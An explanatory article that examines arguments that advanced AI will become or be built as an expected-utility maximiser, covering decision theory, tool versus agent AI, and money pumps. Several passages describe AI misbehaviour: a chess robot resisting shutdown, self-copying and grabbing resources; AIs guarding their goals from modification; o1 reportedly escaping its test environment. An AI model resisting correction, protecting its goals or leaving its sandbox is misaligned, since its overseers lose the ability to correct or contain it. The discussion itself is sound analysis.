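# Why advanced AI might be built as, or become, a maximiser of a utility function

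## What is a utility maximiser, and who argued that advanced AI would be one?

A utility maximiser is an agent that assigns a number to every possible result of its actions and takes the action with the highest average number. Economists have used this as their model of a rational decision-maker since the 1940s, and AI researchers later adopted it as a model of what an intelligent machine should do. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro went further and argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems that improve themselves will converge on this design, whatever design they start from. Writers on AI safety took up the claim because a machine that competently maximises the wrong thing could do great harm.

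Two arguments support the claim that advanced AI would be a utility maximiser. The first is that maximising a utility function is a useful way to choose actions, so human designers and self-improving machines will adopt it. The second is that a machine that already pursues a goal in this way has reason to build stronger machines with the same goal, so the design persists once it exists.

### Outcomes, utilities and expected utility

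An outcome is a way that things may turn out after an action. For a delivery robot it might be the number of parcels that reach their addresses by evening. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. The robot cannot know in advance which outcome will follow, so it also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

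EU(*a*) = the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose each delivered parcel is worth one unit of utility, and the robot must choose between loading ten parcels and loading twelve. Its probability of completing the round is 0.9 with ten parcels and 0.7 with twelve. If it fails, it delivers nothing. The expected utility of loading ten is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and that of loading twelve is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 = 8.4. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so this robot loads ten parcels, even though delivering twelve would be the best outcome.

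The term "optimiser" is broader than "utility maximiser" and covers any system that selects actions by how well their predicted results score on a goal. A robot that judged each plan only by its best possible result would recklessly load twelve parcels, but it would still be an optimiser.

Two different changes would make the maximiser switch to the larger load. If repairs to the road raised the chance of completing the longer round from 0.7 to 0.8, its expected utility would rise to 9.6. Or the depot might care a good deal about clearing its shelves, so that the full twelve parcels had a utility of 15; then the larger load would score 10.5 at the old probability. The first change is to the robot's beliefs and the second to its preferences. (Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, changes nothing, because the order of the actions stays the same.)

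The theory strictly separates a rational agent's preferences from its beliefs. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes an agent with a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs. The agent lists its possible actions, works out the consequences of each, including the distant ones, and takes the action that best serves its goals. It then observes what happened and corrects its beliefs, but not its utility function. *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011) makes the same division in a simple model of an AI mind, which has a world model to predict the effects of actions and a utility function to rank the states of the world that might result.

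### Computing a utility and behaving as if one did

Suppose a second delivery robot has an engineer who did the arithmetic above once, on paper, and gave it a single rule, to load ten at this depot. The two robots look identical to an observer, but only the first computes expected utilities. The second is merely an as-if maximiser, a system whose behaviour fits some utility function whether or not it computes one.

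Sometimes we can tell them apart by looking inside. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Inspecting Deep Blue might well reveal that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones, even though no inspection could establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov.

Neither kind of robot needs to want anything the way a person does. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses words such as "goals", "fears" and "beliefs" of AI throughout, but notes that readers may take them all as metaphors, because a sufficiently agentic system that maximises an objective will act as if it had such states. The two robots differ in how they work, and that difference would remain even if everybody agreed that neither has a mind.

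The mechanism matters because the best-known theorem in this area does not cover it. As Omohundro (2009) states the expected utility theorem in *AGI-08 Talk*, an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or else be open to losses that bring it no benefit by its own standards. The standard example is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off. Even if we accept the theorem in full, the robot with its one rule satisfies it at the depot just as well as the robot that does the sums.

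### Choice machines and situation-action machines

The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher distinguishes situation-action machines from choice machines, and Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) brought the distinction into the discussion of advanced AI in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*. A situation-action machine has rules that link particular situations directly to actions. A choice machine has a utility function over outcomes and can select the action that maximises expected utility. Its goals are therefore explicit, while those of a situation-action machine are implicit, because whoever wrote the rules had a purpose in mind but did not represent it in the machine.

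Suppose a bridge on the delivery round is closed. A situation-action machine with the rule "load ten, cross the bridge, turn left" has no instruction for this case, because the rule's author never thought of it. A choice machine can predict where the other roads lead, score the results and pick a detour. Shulman and colleagues grant that situation-action machines can produce sophisticated behaviour, but argue that they are rigid and cope badly with new situations. Many real agents fall between the two types, with goals that are partly explicit and partly implicit.

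Their use of the distinction is easy to misread as a forecast. Shulman and colleagues were writing for researchers in machine ethics, a field that looks for ways to make artificial agents behave well, and they observed that much of the field's work relied on four assumptions:

- the agents cannot alter their own architecture;
- humans are more powerful than the agents, and can therefore give them reasons to cooperate;
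- designers can test the agents in surroundings much like those where the agents will work;
- design proceeds in small steps, with people supervising.

While these conditions hold, a designer can leave a good deal implicit, because the surroundings help keep the behaviour on course. For an AI far more capable than people, any of the four might fail. Shulman and colleagues conclude that designers would then *need* to build something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect those of humanity. This is advice about safety, but it gives the forecast some indirect support, because the flexibility that makes choice machines attractive to a safety researcher would also make them attractive to anyone who wants a capable product. Shulman and colleagues do not draw that inference themselves.

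### The claim from 2007 to 2010

Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, spoke on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on AI and the future of humanity. He started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better machines. Omohundro argued that some things can be predicted about a machine even after it has redesigned itself many times. Neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers start out very different, but he argued that self-improvement makes them more alike, until they all have the architecture he found in John von Neumann's work on microeconomics: a utility function, a set of beliefs, and a choice of the action with the highest expected utility.

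The older proofs in economics began with axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's choices have to meet. Omohundro saw that these were a poor starting point for machines, since a system with a complicated history may not obey them. He argued instead from what an agent wastes when it breaks the axioms. Such an agent has what he calls a vulnerability, a situation in which it uses up space, time, matter or energy and gets nothing it values in return. His example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving in a circle.

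Omohundro explains why the vulnerabilities should disappear by contrasting self-improvement with evolution. A bird once attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Birds had not evolved around shiny bumpers, and natural selection removes only the irrational behaviour that harms animals in situations that actually arise. A self-improving system can examine its own design and repair a flaw before any situation exposes it. The limit of this process is an expected-utility maximiser. In a talk in March 2008, Omohundro added that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. With that condition, his thesis implies that systems will move towards maximising, and how close they get depends on the resources each repair requires.

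The later and better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argues that one drive will lead self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that another will then lead almost all systems to protect those functions from modification.

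The first of these drives goes beyond the theorem, and he argues for it separately. The builders of an early system may leave its goal implicit in an algorithm. If the system can foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, it should write its present goal down clearly so that their changes serve it. This is an argument for real choice machines. It is the easier part of the case to challenge, because it presupposes a system that can already reason about its future versions and has a goal definite enough to write down.

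The essay *AI prediction case study 5* examines Omohundro's paper as a forecast and finds that it relies on a key assumption, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. It also points out that Omohundro cites people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, although some people have no such desire and by the same standard count against it. Omohundro has a partial answer, since he says that the economic theory describes AIs much better than it describes humans. But if humans are poor models for AIs, then the humans who do pursue self-improvement are poor evidence too, and the thesis has to rest on the reasoning alone. Nearly two decades later the premise is still in dispute, as the title of Salib's paper shows.

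By 2010 the claim had become part of the standard case for concern at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and colleagues state it in one sentence, citing Omohundro's 2008 paper and adding no new derivation: "Many AIs will converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal." Their wording is milder than Omohundro's, which covered almost every sufficiently powerful system. They also use a different example, in which AIs develop under evolutionary pressure and selection favours whatever values lead to the most reproduction. In that case competition produces the tendency to maximise, without any machine needing to examine its own design.

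The idea behind the second argument appears three sections later in the same short paper. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people killed. The paper argues that most utility functions should likewise be stable under reflection, provided that the AI can correctly predict the results of its own modifications. It treats this stability as good news, because if people could build an AI with benevolent goals, the AI would keep them. The paper therefore contains the basic idea behind both arguments, but it uses the two ideas for different purposes and does not join them.

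Nick Tarleton, who co-wrote the 2009 paper with two others, wrote at greater length about the goals of such machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010). In the abstract, he defends Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build a system that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want an AI to have, instead of programming a moral theory into it. He does not claim there that AIs will tend to become maximisers or that maximisers will last, so the abstract gives no reason to credit him with stating the two arguments together. Omohundro's 2008 paper comes closest to doing so among the works of these years, moving directly from why an AI would adopt a utility function to why it would protect it.

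In all these works, the pressure towards maximising utility comes mainly from the machine itself or from evolution. A further paper by Omohundro, in 2014, gave human designers a more prominent role in the argument. Its press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, cites military and economic demand for systems that react quickly and make rational decisions without human input.

### The two arguments, step by step

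With the designers included, the argument from usefulness runs as follows.

1. In a varied and uncertain world, a system that selects actions by expected utility achieves more of a given goal than a system that does not.
2. Designers want systems that achieve more of the goals they set. A system that can change its own design has the same reason to prefer such a method, judged by whatever goal it already has.
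3. Designers and self-improving systems can recognise this advantage, and can build the better design at a price worth paying.
4. Therefore, AI designs developed toward self-improvement will tend to select actions by expected utility.

The argument from persistence starts with a system that is already an optimiser. In this argument, a "successor" is any system that an AI builds, or becomes by changing its own design.

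1. An optimiser selects actions by how well their predicted results score on its present goal.
2. Building a successor is one of the actions open to it.
3. A more powerful optimiser with the same goal will usually bring about results that score higher on that goal than a successor with another goal, or with none, would.
4. The optimiser can predict this, and can build a successor that really has the goal.
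5. Therefore, an optimiser will tend to produce more powerful optimisers with the same goal, and this kind of system, once reached, will persist.

The argument from usefulness is about which designs get built, and the argument from persistence is about which designs last. Either could hold without the other. If designers constantly built maximisers because they sell well, but no maximiser could reliably pass on its goal, many maximisers would exist at any time, with goals that drift from one generation to the next. If maximisers were expensive and rarely built, but did pass on their goals reliably, a single one built by accident or by an eccentric could start a line of successors that all keep the same goal.

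People often express the second conclusion by calling optimisers a stable attractor. In the study of dynamic processes, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. The persistence argument supports only the claim that systems remain optimisers once they are optimisers. The argument from usefulness, or some other account, is needed to explain how other systems become optimisers. Omohundro claims that the starting design makes no difference. In these terms, he is claiming that the basin of attraction, the set of all starting states from which a process ends in a given attractor, includes nearly every AI design capable of improving itself.

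Neither argument favours one goal over another, but they also differ in how much the initial goal matters. Omohundro applies the argument from usefulness to agents that seek money, peace, happiness, chess victories or theorems, and reaches the same conclusion for each. The argument from persistence makes the initial goal matter far more. Suppose the depot's engineers give their robot a utility of one for every parcel that leaves the van, when they meant every parcel that reaches its address. According to the argument from usefulness, the robot will be good at getting parcels out of the van, whether or not they reach their addresses. According to the argument from persistence, its successors will keep the same goal and be better at achieving it.

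## Why would designers choose systems that select actions by expected utility?

A utility maximiser works out what to do at the moment it has to act. A designer could instead settle a machine's behaviour in advance, by writing rules for it or training fixed habits into it. The argument from usefulness depends on the claim that working things out on the spot achieves more, and that the gain outweighs the drawbacks.

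To choose an action, the machine proposes several, predicts their possible outcomes with its world model, scores those outcomes with its utility function, and takes the one with the highest expected utility. It then observes what happens and starts again.

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying ten parcels and finds the bridge closed. It can wait for the bridge to reopen, take the long north road, or take a narrow lane to the south. Parcels count as before, but each unit of energy used now reduces utility by half a unit. The last column shows the scores if each unit of energy reduces utility by one unit instead.

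| Plan | Chance of finishing | Energy used | Expected utility, energy at 0.5 | Expected utility, energy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the bridge | 0.4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| North road | 0.95 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| South lane | 0.8 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

At the old energy price the robot takes the north road, and at the new price it takes the south lane.

### What designers gain from the loop

The robot's builders did not have to think about closed bridges. Shulman and colleagues attribute this flexibility to Drescher's choice machines, but it is limited by the world model. If the robot's map lacks the south lane, the robot cannot propose it. If the model ignores ice, the robot will confidently predict a safe trip down a frozen hill. The loop copes well with new combinations of familiar things, but much less well with entirely new things.

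The utility function also puts conflicting aims on one scale. The separate instructions "deliver as many parcels as you can" and "save energy" would conflict here, because taking the north road delivers the most parcels on average and waiting uses the least energy. Specifying how many parcels a unit of energy is worth determines which option is better.

That price is also easy to change. When energy became more expensive, the engineers changed one number and left the robot's information about roads and batteries unchanged.

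Finally, the robot can use extra computation to make better choices. With a faster processor it could compare 300 routes instead of three, or look further along each one, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer on any processor. Comparing more routes can never lower the best predicted score, but it can lead to a worse actual result, because a larger search is more likely to find a route that looks good only because the map is wrong.

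### A rule table with a million rows

Keeping goals separate from knowledge makes it easier to change a system's goal. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe the robot's situation, such as whether the bridge is open, whether it is raining and whether the battery is more than half full. A table that lists an action for every combination has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. If the depot starts to carry glassware, the goal becomes delivering as many parcels unbroken as possible, and any row might now hold the wrong action. Somebody would have to check every row, which would take about twelve days of continuous work at one row per second. With a planner, a machine that runs the selection loop, they would only have to replace the scoring function.

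This comparison slightly overstates the planner's advantage. Few engineers would write out such a table, since one general rule can cover thousands of rows. The planner's knowledge carries over to a new goal only if its model predicts the outcomes that matter for that goal. A model that predicts arrival times but not bumps won't help it carry glassware safely. The planner's flexibility also requires more computation on every trip, because it has to search for an action that a table-based system could simply look up.

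A designer might try to make the goal changeable without a planner by adding the goal as another input to the rules. With ten possible goals, the table grows to 10,485,760 rows. That is too many to write by hand, but a neural network can learn such a mapping from examples. The trained network has no part labelled as a world model and no separate scoring function. If it performed as well as a planner on every goal, the case for building a planner would look rather weak.

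### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works, whether or not anybody built a model into it. For this large class of agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it.

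*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use "world model" for things as different as video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state at every step. It is a fixed rule that maps the history so far and a goal to one action. A goal is a chain of up to *n* sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such chains. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault.

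The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. Given all this, anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can work out each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works nine times in ten (P = 0.9) and an agent has a failure rate of 0.1. If the agent can handle chains of 11 sub-goals, the error in its estimate of P is at most 0.14. The limit falls to about 0.045 for chains of 101 sub-goals and about 0.014 for 1,001. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit at 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so a competent agent may know nothing about such events.

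In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible sub-goals. If a competent agent pursues A when either A or B would satisfy its goal, A cannot be much harder to achieve than B. The agent's choices across enough well-chosen pairs determine the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also show that the need for a model comes from long tasks. If every goal has to be achieved by the next action, an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

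Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability and stochasticity. It also extends the result to less general agents by using goals that combine only two alternatives. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* covers agents that see only part of their environment, if the environment can be reset so that the same situations come up again.

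For the argument from usefulness, the theorem supports including a world model in the design, but not a utility function. The proof takes goals as inputs and assumes the agent is skilled at achieving them, so it cannot show that the agent scores outcomes. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. They also avoid the axioms of rational choice, which they say current agents do not satisfy. This makes the theorem stronger than the older results in one way, because one can fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a machine that acts at random, without finding out anything about what the machine has learned.

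A designer whose agent already contains a good world model has less reason to avoid having it score predicted outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The hard part, building the model, is already done, and Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can be used to find good behaviour for any well-defined objective without new experience of the environment.

### Can one scale hold every aim?

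Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues that a single scale of utility is unsuitable for machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Eckersley grants that public bodies already use such scales. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a money value on a statistical life, and Britain's National Health Service gives a fixed value to each year of life, adjusted for its quality. But he argues that any such scale, if a machine applies it consistently, will in some case recommend something that nearly everyone finds appalling.

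Suppose a system tries to maximise average wellbeing in a population of 1,000 people who each have a wellbeing of 100. Adding another 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95. Adding one person in agony at −1,000 lowers it only to about 98.9, so a system choosing between the two would add the person in agony. Maximising total wellbeing avoids this result but can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one in which everybody is very happy. A weighted mixture of average and total wellbeing does not help much, because a large rise in population can make the average count for almost nothing. Eckersley builds on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions.

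Eckersley proposes that such systems should leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or hold explicit uncertainty about which is better. If a set of conditions would otherwise force the ranking into a cycle, at least two of the comparisons must become uncertain, because if only one were, the others would together imply its answer. Eckersley lists several things the machine could do when it meets an unranked pair, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but admits that none is ideal.

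*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason to leave options unranked. People often have not decided how two of their values compare, and a machine that ranks the outcomes anyway may reliably steer them towards one outcome before they decide.

These are good reasons for some designers to do without a complete utility function, particularly in hospitals and courts, but they are weaker grounds for predicting what designers will do. Theorems about population ethics don't affect a firm that sells delivery robots, and the firm needs its robot to choose a route. A system that leaves some options unranked could also keep most of the loop, since it would still propose plans and predict their results, and would lack only the single number at the end.

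### How much maximising can a designer afford?

Even a designer with no doubts about the scale has to consider how much computation it takes to maximise expected utility. Suppose a machine can make one of S observations and take one of A actions at each of N steps. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes roughly N × S^N × A^N operations. With three observations, three actions and ten steps, that is about 35 billion operations, or 35 seconds on a computer that does a billion a second. With twenty steps, the same computer would need about 7,700 years.

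Omohundro accepted this. The abstract of a talk he gave in 2011, on the website of his company Self-Aware Systems, grants that fully rational minds are too expensive to run on today's computers. His answer, which he developed in 2012, was to ask what a perfectly rational designer would build for a machine with limited computing power. The best design changes as the power increases:

1. With almost no computation, the machine always does the same thing. If the reward is always on the left, going left is the best policy there is.
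2. With a little more, it looks up a response to what it senses.
3. Next, it learns a few facts that its designer did not know, such as which of two levers pays better.
4. With more again, it deliberates, which means that it builds models of its surroundings and chooses actions by reasoning about them.
5. It then begins to model parts of its own reasoning and to improve them.
6. A self-improving system can model all of its own behaviour and redesign itself completely.
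7. With enough computation, it maximises expected utility exactly.

The progression supports building planners only where the task rewards planning. Every design on the list is the best one for some environment, and Omohundro uses this to explain why insects survive alongside mammals, because a large brain wastes resources in a simple niche. Extra computation also tends to bring diminishing gains, so a sensible designer stops when the next improvement no longer justifies the resources it needs. Designers may therefore never have reason to turn a thermostat into a planner. The designer in this model is also idealised and can find the best possible program of any given size, whereas real engineers choose among the few methods they know how to build.

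Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources. They cite a result by the economist Modibo Camara that separates utility functions by how hard they are to maximise. For some simple classes, an agent can work out its choices in a reasonable time. For a large class of others, no practical method finds the choices that maximise expected utility, so the agent has to approximate, which can mean violating the axioms of rational choice. If it insists on satisfying the axioms, it might have to give up even approximately good results by its original utility function. They also cite Adam Bales's argument that behaving like a maximiser can have large drawbacks and limited benefits.

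A system can be useful without maximising expected utility exactly. Deep Blue beat Kasparov after examining a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Premise 1 of the argument from usefulness compares systems that select actions by expected utility with systems that do not, and an approximate maximiser can still be the better of the two.

But a designer who has given up exactness can choose from many kinds of shortcut. Some keep the loop of search and scoring but look fewer steps ahead or consider fewer plans. Others replace scoring with habits and rules of thumb, or stop at the first plan that is good enough, as a satisficer does. Which shortcut works best depends on the task and can't be determined from the abstract theory. Given this objection, we can still expect machines with varied tasks and plentiful computation to choose partly by search and scoring, but we have little reason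 to expect them to be expected-utility maximisers in the strict sense.

### Tools that advise and services that cooperate

The alternatives so far have all been machines that act, but Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, asked why the machine should act at all. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He called a system a "tool" if it calculates which action would maximise some parameter and shows the result to a person, and an "agent" if it makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most or all modern software, and so could leave the execution out.

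Karnofsky's tool still proposes plans, predicts their results and scores them, but a person chooses which one to carry out. His objection is therefore a weak argument against building systems that search for high-scoring plans, though it is a much better argument against assuming that such systems must also make that choice.

Supporters of the Singularity Institute had told Karnofsky that advanced AI would come from programs rewriting themselves, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a better tool. They had also told him that people would build agents in a race for power. He did not really deny this, but answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore advice about safe utility functions, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

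*Tools want to become agents* describes a problem with AI tools that only suggest plans. Suppose someone asks such a tool for the best plan that uses only resources they own. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The person can still refuse. But the plan would score highest on the parameter they chose, and someone who has followed a hundred good plans from the same tool may not examine the next one closely.

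In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler observes that studies of superintelligence usually picture a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He starts instead from how AI systems are made. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he reasons that AI comes from research and development, that research and development consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks. The result is a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Together, these services can do anything a general intelligence could, although none of them needs to be a general intelligence itself.

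Drexler's model includes agents. He calls them "a class of service-providing products" and denies that they are a necessary engine of progress, in a sentence quoted in a forum's encyclopedia entry (Pablo, 2022). He later added that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted, according to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. But he disputes the step from "AI will be very capable" to "AI will be one agent with one goal".

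### Would agents outcompete tools?

The best-known reply to Karnofsky, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes an economic argument and a technical one.

The economic argument is that a human supervisor holds a system back more as the machine improves. If the supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. From around 2007, he reports, games were increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Users also want the result more than the advice, as when a driver asks for directions in order to reach a destination.

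The technical part of the argument is that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next will learn faster than one that just processes what it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves from records of games. It became superhuman only after it began to play against itself and could explore positions that had not come up in human games.

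Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof compares the best possible system of each kind and ignores what they cost. People still buy plain penknives, even though a penknife with a corkscrew can do everything a plain one can. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train, and that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption. But he expects the pressure towards agents to continue.

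Gwern's use of "agent" is very broad, however. It covers networks that choose which part of an image to examine more closely, and programs that tune their own training. Many of these make useful choices without a utility function over the state of the world. Even if Gwern is right that designers will build systems that act, it takes a further argument to show that these systems will maximise expected utility.

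### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 show

By 2025, AI companies were selling agents that write and run programs, search the web and operate other software over many steps, without a person approving each one. In 2026 such products were in wide use. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because users want them, which makes it good business. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The book argues for alarm and the page chooses examples that support it, but the commercial point is hard to dispute. So far, events have favoured Gwern's economic prediction over Karnofsky's view that tools should be our default picture of advanced AI.

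On other points, the two sides seem more evenly matched. The language model inside one of these agents learned most of what it knows by predicting text people had already written, which is much closer to the passive learning that Gwern thought inferior. Further training by trial and error then made it better at acting. Gwern himself remarks on how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. The separation that Karnofsky wanted also partly survives, because the same model can either suggest a change to a program and wait for approval or make the change itself, depending on how the user sets it up.

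Drexler's picture also fits these products reasonably well. A typical agent calls on a search engine, a program that runs code, and sometimes other models, and its makers sell it alongside chat assistants and translation services. Evidence that a single agent does the work better than a bundle of services would count against his picture, but the fact that companies sell agents does not show this.

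It also doesn't show that customers want utility maximisers. In the usual agent, the model writes out a next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The model may list some alternatives and weigh them in words, but it doesn't have to assign probabilities to outcomes or average their scores. A company can satisfy every customer who wants an agent without finding out whether the model does these things.

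## Does an agent that does not maximise expected utility lose out?

According to an older argument, any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades in which it keeps paying for nothing. Customers would notice a product doing this, even if they never asked whether it maximised expected utility. On this view, a capable machine would avoid such losses and so come to behave like a maximiser, whether or not anybody had asked for one.

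The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with a thought experiment about trading. Nobody disputes the theorem, and the simplest trades in the thought experiment do lead to losses. It is much harder to show that such trades justify all of the theorem's assumptions.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern began with preferences and derived utilities from them. Their agent compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

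- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent, which means that it ranks them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds, whatever Z is.
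- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the best result of the delivery robot's round is delivering twelve parcels and the worst is ending up in the river, we can give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. If the robot is then indifferent between delivering ten parcels for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of delivering twelve and a 5% chance of the river, delivering ten has a utility of 0.95. Completeness guarantees that the robot can compare the ten parcels with the gamble whatever the gamble's probabilities, and continuity helps guarantee a point where its preference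 switches. Transitivity and independence keep the utilities consistent, so that averaging them gives the right ranking of more complicated lotteries.

If an agent breaks one of the conditions, no utility function represents its preferences in this way. The theorem does not show whether this harms the agent.

### Three dollars for nothing

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any of the three for the one it prefers to it. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both offers and ends up with A again, but three dollars poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) makes the trader a university dean in 1955, who charges a job candidate $20 for each change of contract and returns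 the original contract after taking $60.

This money pump works only on an agent that decides on each offer without considering later ones. Suppose the agent knows that there will be exactly three offers and works backwards from the last. If it held B at the third offer, it would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and three dollars less, and it would rather have C and be only one dollar down. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C for one dollar, which it prefers to A.

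Gustafsson repairs the pump by moving the payment to the start. The trader first offers to go away for a dollar. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, he will offer C for A. The agent again works backwards. At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a dollar, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B by more than a dollar. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it can predict that, given its preferences, it would not carry out that plan.

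A similar trick works against some violations of independence. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first, so independence requires the same order in both. Suppose a woman with these preferences holds the 20% ticket, which pays out if she wins a one-in-four draw and then a second draw at 80%. She knows that if she wins the first draw, a trader will offer her $3,000 for her remaining chance, and that she will accept. This in effect turns her ticket into a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less. So she pays the trader a dollar in advance not to make the offer, and keeps the ticket she already had.

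### From avoiding losses to satisfying every axiom

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to repair such irrationalities (whether they really would is a separate matter), and added in his 2008 talk that rivals in a market have an incentive to look for them and take money from whoever has them. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in essays of 2015 and 2019, and compared the many theorems about rational choice to spotlights that all shine on the same structure. Their shared argument runs like this:

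1. An agent that breaks any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that gives it a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not accept such a series.
3. Therefore sufficiently capable agents satisfy all four axioms, and so behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The three-dollar pump supports premise 1 only for agents whose preferences form a cycle. If an agent avoids sure losses, we can conclude that it has no such cycles, but to conclude that it satisfies *every* axiom, we need a pump for each one.

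In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the results that AI safety writers usually cite for premise 1 and found that none establishes it.

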